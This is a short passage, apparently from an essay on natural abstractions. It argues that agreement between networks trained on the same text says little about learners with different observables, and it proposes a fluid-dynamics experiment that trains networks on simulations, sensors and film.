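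Agreement between networks trained on the same text is still informative. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem requires two models to make the same predictions, and such networks come fairly close. If networks with very different designs agree, their concepts probably don't depend much on design. But the comparison provides little evidence about a learner that starts from different observables.

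A more informative experiment would train two networks on data that people had not already described in words. One could learn from simulations of the molecules in a set of fluids, and the other from pressure and temperature sensors in the same fluids. If the first network built coarse variables that matched the second's, human language couldn't explain the agreement. A third network trained on films of the fluids in motion would show whether the match extends to another level.
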